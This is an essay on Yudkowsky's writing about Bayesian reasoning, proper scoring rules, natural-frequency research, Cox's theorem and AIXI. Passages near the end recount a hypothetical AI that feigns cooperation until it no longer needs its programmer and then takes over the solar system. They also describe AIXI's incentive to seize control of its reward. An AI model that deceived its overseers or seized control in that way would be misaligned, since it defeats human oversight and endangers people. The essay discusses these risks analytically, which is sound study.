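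He then changed the test's error rates to show how each rate affects the answer. If the test still catches 80 per cent of cancers but flags only one healthy woman in a million, a woman with a positive result has a 99.988 per cent chance of having cancer. If it catches 80 per cent of cancers and also flags 80 per cent of healthy women, a positive result leaves her chance at 1 per cent, because the test is no more informative than a light that turns red at random. If it flags 9.6 per cent of healthy women and no women with cancer, a flagged result proves that she is healthy, even if the clinic calls it "positive".

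The likelihood ratio for a positive result on the ordinary mammogram is 80/9.6, or 25 to 3. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of 25 to 297, a probability of 7.8 per cent again. Yudkowsky followed the physicist Jaynes's suggestion to measure odds and evidence in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio. Ratios can then be combined by adding their decibels instead of multiplying.

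Measuring in decibels gives the sliding picture a scale. In one of the essay's examples, barrels hold plastic eggs, and an egg with a pearl is three times as likely to be blue as an empty one. Finding that an egg is blue raises the chance of a pearl from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent in a barrel where pearls are rare, from 40 to 67 per cent where they are fairly common, and from 99.9 to 99.966 per cent where nearly every egg has one. In decibels, all three increases are the same size, 4.8.

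Decibels also make it easy to combine tests. A woman with a 1 per cent chance of cancer starts at about −20 decibels. Positive results on three independent tests, worth 9, 13 and 5 decibels, bring her to +7, or odds of about 5 to 1, a little over 80 per cent. Adding decibels only works if the tests are independent, which was Goertzel's worry on SL4 the year before. Yudkowsky stated this condition, but he knew of no real test that was independent of mammography, so he invented one, the Tams-Braylor Division Test. Readers who went on to add up evidence on messier questions got little help from the essay with evidence that overlapped.

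He was more careful about the likelihood ratio, which he said does not fully describe a test. A test that detects 8 per cent of cancers and flags 0.96 per cent of healthy women has the same ratio as the mammogram, so a positive result from either is equally strong evidence of cancer. But a negative mammogram lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.22 per cent, while a negative result from the weaker test would lower it only to 0.93 per cent.

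Doctors overreact to the mammogram, but people can also underreact to evidence. Yudkowsky described a 1966 experiment with two bags of red and blue poker chips, one 70 per cent red and the other 70 per cent blue. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws 12 chips, putting each back before drawing the next, and gets 8 reds and 4 blues. Most people put the chance that it is the mainly red bag at 70 to 80 per cent. Each blue cancels out a red, which leaves four reds, and each of those favours the mainly red bag by 7 to 3. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 2,401 to 81, or a chance of about 97 per cent. A reader who learned only to distrust strong evidence from the mammogram problem would therefore tend to make the chip estimate too low.

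### From medical tests to theories

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky turned to questions without known rates. He had asked people in an internet chat channel whether they expected a nuclear war within 20 years. One man didn't, but he thought biological warfare would kill 99.4 per cent of humanity within ten years. When asked why not 100 per cent, he said he was an optimist. Yudkowsky pointed out that the man would be about equally likely to be an optimist whether or not such a war was going to kill everyone. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so his optimism is no evidence either way.

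This is a good use of the theorem, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves any prior unchanged. But it doesn't help anyone decide how likely the war is. The essay's joke answer to the question of where priors come from is "Never ask that question." Yudkowsky then answered seriously that priors are true or false like anything else, and that researchers can check them by counting. That works for breast cancer rates but not for a war that kills everyone, because there has never been one. The same problem had divided Bayesians and frequentists long before he wrote.

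His argument about science begins with the mammogram. A positive result raises the woman's probability of cancer from 1 to 7.8 per cent, and she has a 10.3 per cent chance of getting one. A negative result, which has a chance of 89.7 per cent, lowers it to 0.22 per cent. Weighted by these chances, the two posteriors average exactly 1 per cent, the prior. The average always equals the prior, so no experiment can support a theory whatever the result. If one result would raise the theory's probability, the opposite result must lower it.

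From this, Yudkowsky derived Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, and a version of Popper's claim that observations can refute a theory but never confirm it. When a theory predicts a result with certainty and the result occurs, the likelihood ratio may still be small, since other theories may predict the same result. Newton's theory of gravity made many successful predictions that turned out to follow from Einstein's theory too. But if someone observes a result that had a 0.0001 per cent chance under the theory and a 1 per cent chance otherwise, the odds against the theory rise 10,000-fold. Yudkowsky concluded that refutation is usually much stronger than confirmation, but that Popper was wrong to treat it as a different kind of reasoning.

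The mathematics is sound, but the 1 per cent is an average over every other theory that might be true, including those nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky granted that no one can survey all the alternatives, and gave this as the reason confirmation is never final. The same problem affects refutation, since the 10,000 also depends on that average. His claim that a "Bayesian revolution" was dethroning Popper had even weaker support. His bibliography covers statistics, medical judgment and psychology, but includes no historians or philosophers of science.

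### A score for predictions

*A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (Yudkowsky, 2005) takes up the argument about theories, and Yudkowsky warns at the start that not every Bayesian will agree with it. It opens with a story about a physics teacher who shows her students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students write down explanations such as air currents or odd patterns of metal in the plate, but none of them writes that this looks impossible. The teacher had turned the plate round before they came in.

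Yudkowsky thought the students could "explain" the plate because their words would have fitted any pattern of heat equally well. To show what they had done wrong, he compared probability to a lump of clay that a forecaster has to spread over all the possible outcomes. She can put more on one outcome only by taking it from another.

The next step is to reward her for where she put the clay. Paying her in proportion to the clay on the outcome that occurs encourages her to exaggerate. Suppose a light flashes red 60 per cent of the time, and blue and green 20 per cent each. If she divides a dollar's worth of clay in those proportions, she earns 44 cents a round on average, but if she puts it all on red, she earns 60. A *proper scoring rule* pays her most, on average, when she reports the probabilities she believes.

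There are many such rules, and Yudkowsky narrowed them down with a second requirement. A forecaster's score should not depend on whether we count two events as two predictions or one. Say she gives green a 60 per cent chance on the first flash, and gives blue a 25 per cent chance on the second if the first is green. She has then given the sequence green-blue a chance of 15 per cent, since probabilities multiply. Her scores for the two flashes should add up to her score for the sequence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened:

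Score = log₂(p)

With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. The score is zero for someone who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else. Apart from the choice of unit, this is the only reasonably smooth rule that satisfies both requirements.

Yudkowsky also described an experiment by Tversky and the psychologist Ward Edwards in which 70 per cent of the cards were blue and the rest red, in random order. Participants earned a nickel for each card they guessed correctly. The best strategy was to guess blue every time, which would have been right for 70 per cent of the cards, but participants guessed blue only about 76 per cent of the time. Someone who guessed blue 70 per cent of the time would be right for only 58 per cent of the cards.

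If the experimenters had used the logarithmic rule and asked for probabilities, the best answer would have been 70 per cent. These are the scores, in bits, for several reports:

| Reported chance of blue | Score when the card is blue | Score when it is red | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −2.00 |

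The average for the second row is 0.7 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.74) = −0.88. A forecaster who reports 90 per cent scores slightly better on the blue cards but much worse on the red ones, so her average is −1.10. She would have scored better by admitting that she had no idea and reporting 50 per cent. If she reports 100 per cent for blue and a red card turns up, her score is minus infinity, and no later success can raise it.

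The scoring rule doesn't have to be that harsh. A rule based on squared errors is also proper, and it limits how much a forecaster can lose on one card. Yudkowsky rejected it with a joke about ordinary statisticians and the objection that it doesn't add up across predictions in the way he wanted. Someone who thinks even good forecasters sometimes blunder might prefer it.

He distinguished two things that the score rewards. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often she is right, and discrimination is her ability to tell true answers from false ones. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can be perfectly calibrated on ten yes-or-no questions by answering "50 per cent" each time, which scores −10 bits. Someone who knows more can score higher even if she is overconfident. If she is 90 per cent confident in every answer and gets eight right, she scores −7.9,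 though reporting 80 per cent would have raised her score to −7.2.

If anyone had applied this scoring rule to Yudkowsky's own 2001 probability curve for the date of the Singularity, the curve would have scored worse than one that put more probability on later years.

### What vagueness costs

Yudkowsky used the same rule to compare theories. Suppose an experiment gives a whole number from 0 to 99, such as the number of cents in a supermarket price. A precise theory gives 51 a 90 per cent chance. A vague theory gives a 90 per cent chance to the fifties as a whole, so each number from 50 to 59 gets 9 per cent. Someone with no theory gives every number 1 per cent. He added a "stupid theory", which puts 90 per cent on the numbers below 10. Each theory spreads the rest of its clay evenly over the other numbers. He rounded heavily, but the scores in decibels come out as follows:

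| Theory | Result is 51 | 51, then 51 again | 52, 51, 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise (51) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −60.4 |
| Vague (the fifties) | −10.5 | −20.9 | −31.4 |
| No theory | −20.0 | −40.0 | −60.0 |
| Stupid (below 10) | −29.5 | −59.1 | −88.6 |

If the result is 51, the precise theory and the vague one both gave 90 per cent probability to something that happened. But the precise theory put all 90 per cent on 51, while the vague one spread it evenly over ten numbers. The precise theory therefore scores 10 decibels higher, which is a factor of ten. The vague theory can't close the gap by assigning 90 per cent to each of the ten numbers, because its probabilities would then total 900 per cent.

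But one result is not enough reason to believe the precise theory. There are a hundred such theories, one for each number, and only ten vague ones, each about a group such as the fifties. If we think the price is as likely to be fixed as to vary within a group of ten, each precise theory starts with a tenth of the prior of each vague one. After a single 51, the precise theory's lower prior and better prediction cancel out, and the odds are even. A second 51 puts it ahead by 10 to 1. If the prices are 52, 51 and 58, the vague theory wins easily. So a vague theory loses support only when a more precise rival turns out to be right, and a theory that allows for variation scores best when the results do vary.

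Yudkowsky then applied the lesson to theories without numbers. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which escaped from burning things. In his account, they used phlogiston to explain results only after seeing them, so the theory ruled nothing out. He considered it equivalent to complete ignorance, with probability spread evenly over every outcome. He made the same complaint about witch trials, citing a priest's account from 1631. A bad life proved the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches supposedly faked virtue.

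Yudkowsky's modern example was the claim that intelligence is an "emergent" phenomenon, meaning that it arises from many simple parts interacting. He had no objection to a detailed model of how an ant colony's behaviour arises from what the ants do. But he thought that the word alone didn't explain intelligence, because it would fit any way a mind might behave, and that people could replace it with "magical" without losing any information. Four years earlier he had been writing instructions for building an AI, but in these essays AI otherwise comes up mostly in asides. In one, an AI in somebody's basement takes the Sun apart overnight, and Yudkowsky works out what this does to the score of a person who was 99.999 per cent sure the Sun would rise.

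The witch trials are easier to judge by this method than phlogiston or emergence, because the priest recorded what the accusers concluded from each of two opposite facts. Nobody can directly tell how much probability a verbal theory assigns to each outcome, and Yudkowsky admitted that it might take a superhuman intelligence to calculate exactly how vague a vague theory is. He relied on his reading of the history, not a calculated score, when he called phlogiston a theory of complete ignorance.

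Yudkowsky also described a case in which the less exact theory was right. In the nineteenth century, physicists calculated that the Sun could not have burned for more than about 40 million years. Evolution seemed to need hundreds of millions, and the evidence for it was imprecise and came mostly from things biologists had already seen. The physicists' precise calculation was wrong because they didn't know about nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky called theories like evolution "semitechnical". They can build up a large lead over their rivals through many predictions made with only 80 per cent confidence, but he said there was no checklist for telling a good one from nonsense. His readers therefore had a precise rule for numerical forecasts, but had to use their own judgment in most of the arguments they were likely to have.

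### Does it help to count people?

The 2003 essay gives the mammography problem in three forms. The first uses percentages, and the second turns each percentage into a count, such as 96 out of 1,000 women without cancer who test positive. The third uses *natural frequencies*, in which each count is part of an earlier one. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer; 80 of those 100 test positive, and so do 950 of the other 9,900. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (2018) traces this version of the problem to the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage.

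Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) in response to the claim that people's minds are not built for Bayesian reasoning. They argued that nobody can test this claim without specifying the form the information comes in. A pocket calculator's failure with Roman numerals doesn't show that it can't add. They gave people problems in different formats without teaching them Bayesian reasoning first. According to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), 22 per cent of participants answered correctly with probabilities and 48 per cent with frequencies.

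Yudkowsky reported that 46 per cent of doctors solve the third version of the mammography problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) give the same figure for physicians working on four diagnostic tasks, so it is probably an average for all four rather than the rate for mammography alone.

Later experiments also found more correct answers with natural frequencies than with probabilities. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015) compared the two formats on four medical problems given to medical students. On the first problem, 1 per cent of answers were correct with probabilities and 59 per cent with natural frequencies. The gain on each of the others was about 30 percentage points. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (2015) reports a smaller gain across 880 answers to four problems.

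McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, set out to reconcile twenty years of such studies. They published the full meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, in 2017. Its averages are much lower than the figures in Yudkowsky's essay:

| Who answered | Correct with probabilities or percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
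|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 1995 study | 22% | 48% |
| Medical students, 2015 | 7% | 45% |
| Managers, 2015 | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| Average in the 2017 meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

Counting people clearly helps, and the effect has the same direction in every row, but its size is less certain. Yudkowsky wrote that about half of people reason correctly with natural frequencies. That was a fair summary of the early results, but it is about twice the later average. He also said that half would not be good enough for real doctors and patients.

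Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, looked at what the other three-quarters do wrong. Many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues suggest that this may be habit, with people sticking to a method they know even when they have been given an easier one.

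Some readers also gain more than others. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave questionnaires to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those already good with numbers. This may limit the value of an essay that offers a gentle introduction for the "bewildered". Pictures may help more people. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2015) describes a study in which grids showing natural frequencies helped medical patients with poor numeracy more than other patients.

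People who solve the problem with counts may not have learned anything about Bayes' theorem. They only have to find the 80 and the 950 and divide 80 by their sum. They can forget that cancer is rare, because the two numbers already account for it. Yudkowsky granted that supplying the counts would probably be cheating in a mathematics textbook, though he supported it if it helped doctors reach the right conclusion. But a doctor who reads in a leaflet that a test is 90 per cent accurate has to look up how common the disease is and work out the counts herself. An experiment that supplies the counts doesn't test this skill, which is the one she needs.

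Another limit of most of the research is that it doesn't test whether people can come up with the numbers Bayes' theorem needs. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015) explains that the classic experiments used word problems and compared each answer with the one the theorem gives. A word problem usually supplies the prior and both error rates. Yudkowsky also wanted his readers to use the theorem on wars and scientific theories, where they would have to come up with all three numbers themselves.

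Psychologists still disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that people evolved to learn from events one at a time, as they happen, and so handle counts better than percentages. Supporters of the rival "nested sets" account say that counts help because they show clearly which group is inside which, and that anything else that did this would also help. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (2015) complicates both explanations. People gave better answers when they could handle a pack of cards representing the problem, even when the problem used probabilities. But making all the groups visible in the cards did not fully account for the improvement.

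The studies most relevant to Yudkowsky's purposes tried to teach the skill. In 2003 he wrote that people find Bayesian methods very hard to learn and quickly forget them once the tutoring ends. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) reviewed the research in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Training studies show that people can learn to solve these problems and remember how, whether the problems use percentages or counts. In one study described in the 2015 editorial, a short lesson with tree diagrams of natural frequencies also made intelligence analysts' estimates more consistent with one another, though not necessarily more accurate.

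Fenwick and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on why most people fail and more on the few who succeed without help. They think these people learned their methods through practice, as chess players do, and that stating problems as counts is one way to get beginners started. They say that people with mathematical training can do very well on hard problems stated in probabilities, but the evidence they cite is a manuscript that Fenwick and others are still preparing.

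## Why would probability theory matter for designing a safe AI?

Yudkowsky wrote the essays to teach people, but he took probability theory so seriously because of AI. In 2001 he used Bayes' rule as one good tool among many. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he describes how Jaynes's *Probability Theory* changed this by presenting the subject as a set of laws. Breaking them led to paradoxes, and approximating them to save computing time gave worse answers, even when the approximation was unavoidable. Jaynes would solve a problem in several ways to show that every legitimate method gave the same answer. If someone else had reached a different answer, he would track down the faulty step.

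Yudkowsky compared this with the plans he had heard for making AI safe. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The laws of probability give the one correct way to revise a belief, and a reasoner who breaks them ends up in contradictions.
2. The AI builders he had argued with all had different plans for making an AI friendly, and they often made them up when he asked.
3. Someone who says "I don't see why this would fail" is reporting his own ignorance, which is no reason to trust the plan.
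4. Yudkowsky's own designs had no better support. They had seemed like good ideas.
5. A builder who gets this wrong may not survive to try again.

He concluded that he should use a design only if he understood it well enough to see that there was no other way to do it, a standard he took from a line in Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Farthest Shore*. None of his old designs came close, so he threw them out. He took up probability theory and decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and hoped to extend both to a mind that reasons about and rewrites itself.

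Yudkowsky's point about ignorance holds up well. In a subject this new, people fail to see the flaw in a bad plan about as often as they fail to see one in a good plan, so not seeing a flaw has a likelihood ratio near 1. This shows that he needed a strong reason to believe that a design would work, but it doesn't show that he needed a proof that no other design would. Two very different bridges can both carry the traffic, and an engineer can show that hers will stand without ruling out all the others.

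An engineer can also load a test bridge until it breaks. Yudkowsky thought AI builders could not count on such tests, and in 2003 he gave Goertzel an example on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. A programmer believes that morality is rational self-interest and that an AI can improve only at a steady rate. He builds an entirely selfish AI, teaches it that cooperation pays, and punishes it when it doesn't cooperate. The AI behaves well while it depends on him, as he expected. When it becomes clever enough to see that it no longer needs him, it invents a plausible theory of cooperation to keep him happy, and a year later it has turned the solar system into computing hardware.

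The programmer's tests were useless because a selfish AI and a kind one would both have passed them. Goertzel accepted that this could happen, but he had seen nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that gave even a rough probability for it. He expected to learn from experiments with AI systems whether he needed a systematic theory of AI morality. Yudkowsky answered that someone without such a theory can't tell whether he needs one. He also admitted that his confidence rested on a large body of unpublished theory, and that nobody could formally prove that a particular project would end this way. So he was asking Goertzel to accept a warning on much weaker grounds than he demanded for a design. That is defensible, since waiting takes less evidence to justify than switching the machine on, but it left Goertzel with little he could check.

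### What Cox's theorem proves

Jaynes's claim that probability is a law rests on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) applied it to AI programs that attached a "confidence factor" from 0 to 100 to each conclusion. He quoted a writer who insisted that these numbers were not probabilities. Suppose such a program has confidence factors for "the patient's temperature is above 101" and for "the patient has been resting for an hour". If both are true, the patient has a fever, so the program needs a number for the two together. The writer listed three popular rules for this (take the lower number, multiply the two, or average them) and preferred a program called GURU because it offered seven.

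Jaynes pointed out that these rules ignore any connection between the two statements. A patient who has just been exercising is more likely to be hot, so the program needs the probability of a high temperature *given* that the patient has been resting.

Cox's theorem starts from a few assumptions about any scheme of this kind:

- Each degree of belief is a single real number.
- Confidence in "A and B" depends only on confidence in B and on confidence in A given B. A fixed rule F combines the two numbers, and the result rises whenever either of them does.
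- Confidence in "not A" depends only on confidence in A.
- Two correct ways of working out the same thing give the same number.

A program can work out its confidence in three statements together by combining the first two and then adding the third, or by combining the last two and then adding the first. The results have to agree, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Given some technical conditions, any rule that satisfies this equation is multiplication in disguise. There is always a way to relabel the confidence scale so that F simply multiplies. On the new scale,

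p(A and B) = p(B) × p(A|B)

and p(A) + p(not A) = 1. Since "A and B" is the same statement as "B and A", p(B) × p(A|B) must equal p(A) × p(B|A). Dividing both sides by p(B) gives Bayes' theorem. The derivation uses no bets and no long-run frequencies.

The averaging rule fails this test. Take three statements with confidence factors of 90, 50 and 10. Averaging the first two gives 70, and averaging that with 10 gives 40. Starting with the last two instead gives 30, and averaging that with 90 gives 60.

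But the rule of taking the lower number passes, because the answer is 10 in either order. Jaynes overstated the case when he wrote that any rule not equivalent to multiplication would produce demonstrable inconsistencies with more than two statements. Cox's theorem excludes the lower-number rule by assuming that confidence in "A and B" rises whenever confidence in either part does. Under the lower-number rule, raising the middle statement from 50 to 90 leaves the answer at 10, which is poor reasoning but not a contradiction. The theorem therefore depends on some judgments about what sensible beliefs look like, as well as on consistency.

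Someone can also reject the first assumption. If she knows nothing about the balls in an urn, she may prefer to say only that the chance of drawing red is somewhere between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that she has already settled on one number, so it gives her no reason to do so.

The technical conditions of Cox's theorem have also drawn objections. Jaynes replied to critics that in 1966 the mathematician Aczél had removed one condition, the requirement that the rule F be differentiable. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an essay its writer calls an informal ramble, argues that Cox's original version doesn't even cover the roll of a fair die, because the proof needs statements at almost every level of confidence and a die has only 64 possible sets of faces. Later versions fix this by adding assumptions, one of which the essay criticizes for sounding rather frequentist.

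Even where the theorem applies, it leaves most of the work of building an AI undone. It requires beliefs to be consistent with one another but doesn't specify the starting beliefs, so the dispute over priors remains. It also ignores limits on memory and computation. Fully specifying beliefs about 30 yes-or-no statements, including how they depend on one another, takes more than a billion probabilities.

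Probability theory also doesn't supply the hypotheses. One critic raised this objection against Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher whose eight-page plea for Bayesian methods in 1988 drew 62 pages of criticism from 26 authors. Jaynes answered that no other method creates hypotheses either, and that the critic might as well blame a computer for not pushing its own buttons. That is a good answer for a statistician, who can supply the hypotheses herself, but a seed AI would have to generate its own.

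Yudkowsky knew that Cox's theorem concerns beliefs, whereas Friendly AI is mostly about goals. Friendly AI had no comparable theorem, but he took Jaynes's understanding of probability as his standard for understanding it. He wrote that if he mastered his own subject as Jaynes had mastered probability, it would be "at least imaginable" that he could build a Friendly AI and survive.

### The utility maximiser and AIXI

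Decision theory brings in goals by giving each possible outcome a number, its utility. An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that chooses the action with the highest value of

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome|action) × U(outcome)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The probabilities P represent what the agent believes and the utilities U represent what it wants.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined this formula with a universal prior to define a complete agent, called AIXI. On 24 April 2002 he told a mailing list that he had developed a decision maker that makes "optimal decisions in any environment", as long as the environment follows some computable probability distribution. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), which dates back to a technical report of January 2003, begins by noting that decision theory already solves the problem for an agent that knows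 the true prior.

AIXI gets its prior from a method invented by Ray Solomonoff. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)). Short programs therefore count for much more than long ones. It then looks for the plan π with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q)

where R(π, q) is the total reward the agent would receive if it followed the plan and q really were generating its world. It takes the first step of that plan, observes what happens, discards the programs that predicted something else, and starts again.

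Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and one 13 bits long. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so its probability is 8/9. If it is true, the left button earns 1 point and the right button earns nothing. If the longer one is true, the left button earns nothing and the right button earns 10 points. The expected reward is 0.89 points for left and 1.11 for right, so AIXI presses the right button.

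The answer depends on the programming language. In a language where the second program is 20 bits long and the first is still 10, the odds are 1,024 to 1. Pressing the right button is now worth about 0.01 and pressing the left almost 1, so AIXI presses the left. For a system that only predicts, the choice of language matters less as data comes in. But an agent that acts may never get that data, because if its prior makes it nearly certain that the right button brings endless punishment, it will never press the button to find out.

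*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves how serious this is. A standard measure of an agent's intelligence averages its rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. If that prior differs from AIXI's own, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable way of acting can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The paper concludes that this undermines all existing proofs that AIXI is optimal. The choice of prior, the disputed part of Bayesian statistics, is thus also the weak point of the most precise model of a Bayesian agent.

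AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer can run every program. Hutter defined a limited version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps, which takes about t × 2^l steps per decision. With programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, a machine that tested a billion programs a second would need about 40 trillion years. Goertzel made the same point in a November 2002 message to the AGI mailing list, which appears in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. He thought the theory was exciting but that the limited version was not a good way to write an AI program. Another message there gives a more hopeful estimate, that human-level AI would be feasible on ordinary chips.

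Yudkowsky found AIXI useful because it was fully specified. When he found a flaw in someone's plan for an AI, they could promise that the finished system would have a feature to deal with it, but nobody could promise this about AIXI. In 2003 he proposed a test to Goertzel. If Goertzel's approach to AI morality would lead to disaster when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel couldn't see why, he should accept that he was not yet ready to build an AI smarter than humans. Goertzel replied that he was busy, and that whatever he failed to notice about AIXI showed little about Novamente, which he understood far better. Goertzel was partly right, because the two systems had little in common. But the problem that worried Yudkowsky, an AI that behaves well only while it is weak, could arise in either.

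AIXI was in one respect a step back from *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), in which Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its goals as guesses that its programmers could correct. AIXI is uncertain about everything except its goal, which is to collect reward, so it has an incentive to seize control of whatever delivers the reward. Hutter thought AIXI would probably not do this, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term damage. The comparison is weak because securing its supply of reward need not harm an agent the way drugs harm people.

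AIXI has another defect that bears directly on Yudkowsky's interest in machines that rewrite themselves. It models the world as something separate that sends it observations and receives its actions. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that this makes Solomonoff's method a bad foundation for AI, even setting aside the computation it requires, because any real machine is a physical object that its surroundings can damage or change. Yudkowsky gave a related example in 2003 using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that knew it was playing against an exact copy of itself would expect the copy to choose as it did, and would cooperate. AIXI would not recognize that the two choices are linked. Yudkowsky (2015) compared AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of physics problems.

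The usual argument for why a real AI should resemble an expected-utility maximiser is that any other agent is open to exploitation. Bales (2023) examined this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. For example, an AI might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and pay a cent for each swap it likes. A trader could swap its cherry for a banana, the banana for an apple, and the apple for a cherry, leaving the AI with what it had at the start, minus three cents. A capable AI should avoid such losses, so its preferences should not be circular.

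But an AI could also protect itself by refusing to trade, or by remembering what it has already paid. We also learn very little from the conclusion alone that it acts "as if" it maximises utility, because an observer can describe any behaviour this way by assigning a high utility to whatever the agent does. The description is informative only when the utility function is simple, such as the number of points in a game.

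Yudkowsky did not assume that a safe AI would have this structure. In October 2004 he was discussing the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. A correspondent had complained that the design inherited a problem from AIXI. Yudkowsky agreed, in a message that also went to SL4, but told him to drop the assumption that a Friendly AI must use a utility function. Most of the AIXI discussion in these years took place on the AGI list.

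### Is every working mind a Bayesian one?

Yudkowsky's broadest claim was that AI builders use Bayes whether they mean to or not. *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (Yudkowsky, 2008) derives this from physics. Suppose a mind starts with no information about some part of its surroundings and later has ten bits, enough to pick out one possibility in 1,024. Such a match between mind and world doesn't arise by itself, just as a machine doesn't run forever without power. So the mind must have encountered some evidence and shifted its beliefs in the direction Bayes' theorem requires, at least slightly and at least some of the time.

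This conclusion is modest, since even a thermometer meets the condition: its reading comes to match the temperature. One reader objected that evolution could also have put true beliefs in a brain without its owner inferring anything. Another replied that natural selection works like Bayesian inference anyway, and the arithmetic is the same. Suppose half of a population leaves three offspring each in a wet year and the other half leaves one each. The first type then makes up three-quarters of the next generation. Shares of the population take the place of the priors in the urn example, and numbers of offspring take the place of the likelihoods.

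Lloyd (2025), in *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, offers a proof of something similar. He finds that when organisms reproduce at a rate proportional to the free energy (energy available to do work) they can put into reproduction, the probabilities they implicitly assign to states of their environment change according to Bayes' rule. This supports Yudkowsky's view that Bayesian structure can appear where nobody designed it. But the organisms don't have to calculate anything, and a biologist who knew the result would still have to find out how the organisms worked.

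*Against strong bayesianism* criticizes the idea that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal that all good thinking approximates. It begins with Blockhead, an imaginary AI that is just a giant table of the best action for every possible series of inputs. Blockhead would act perfectly, but studying it would teach us nothing about thinking, because it doesn't think. The essay argues that a perfect Bayesian is similar, because it simulates every possible universe and compares the results with its observations, which no limited mind could do even roughly.

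A reader replied by comparing Solomonoff's method to Carnot's engine. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of any heat engine running between two temperatures. In modern units the limit is 1 − (cold/hot), so an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 50 per cent of its heat into work. Nobody can build an engine that reaches the limit, and knowing the equation isn't enough to improve a car. But a designer whose engine reaches 35 per cent knows how much she has left to gain. The reader expected a good AI designer to know Solomonoff's method in the same way.

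Another commenter gave an example from his own work. A large company's spelling and grammar checker contained a calculation that was essentially a prior multiplied by evidence, though after years of changes nobody recognized it as that. When he reconstructed the calculation, he found that it raised two of the terms to different powers, for no good reason he could think of. The different powers had seemed to give better results only because some of the test data was also in the training data. His team fixed the test and made the powers equal, which improved the program. Bayes' theorem strictly requires both powers to be 1, and they still weren't. This is one person's account, but it shows how an ideal can help someone find a mistake without supplying the finished design.

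The Carnot comparison is weaker for a whole mind, because an AI designer cannot measure the right prior the way an engineer can measure both temperatures. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that Carnot's engine beats all others at what engineers want, whereas a coherent Bayesian may not. Even a badly mistaken Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. If a programmer's method for estimating a physical constant produces ranges labelled "95 per cent", but only 1 per cent of them contain the true value, the method has a bug even if her probabilities obey Cox's rules.

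Jaynes considered this sort of long-run record the lesser problem. Suppose two doctors each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned to stop at 100, and the other had planned to continue until the cure rate was clearly above 60 per cent. Orthodox statisticians would analyse the results differently, because the two plans could produce misleading results at different rates. Jaynes thought this absurd, since the data are identical and point to a cure rate of 70 per cent, give or take 5. He has a strong case if the question is what these patients show about the treatment. But a person deciding whether to switch on an AI also wants to know something Jaynes set aside, which is how often designs approved in this way go wrong.

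### Systems that nobody derived

Goertzel saw little use in describing all of Novamente's cooperating processes in terms of probability, but he said a Bayesian could do it by treating the non-probabilistic parts as a way of setting priors. Because such a description is always possible, hearing that Novamente and a rival both had Bayesian structure would not help anyone choose between them. Yudkowsky had objected to "emergence" on the same grounds, and he accepted that "Bayesian" was only a password for anyone who couldn't trace how the probabilities changed.

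Today's leading AI systems came from neither man's approach. Companies build large language models by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. The network assigns probabilities to possible next words, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside it to raise the probability of the word that follows. Engineers usually grade these predictions with the logarithmic score from Yudkowsky's 2005 essay. They use probability theory to measure how well the network predicts, but they do not derive its inner workings from the theory.

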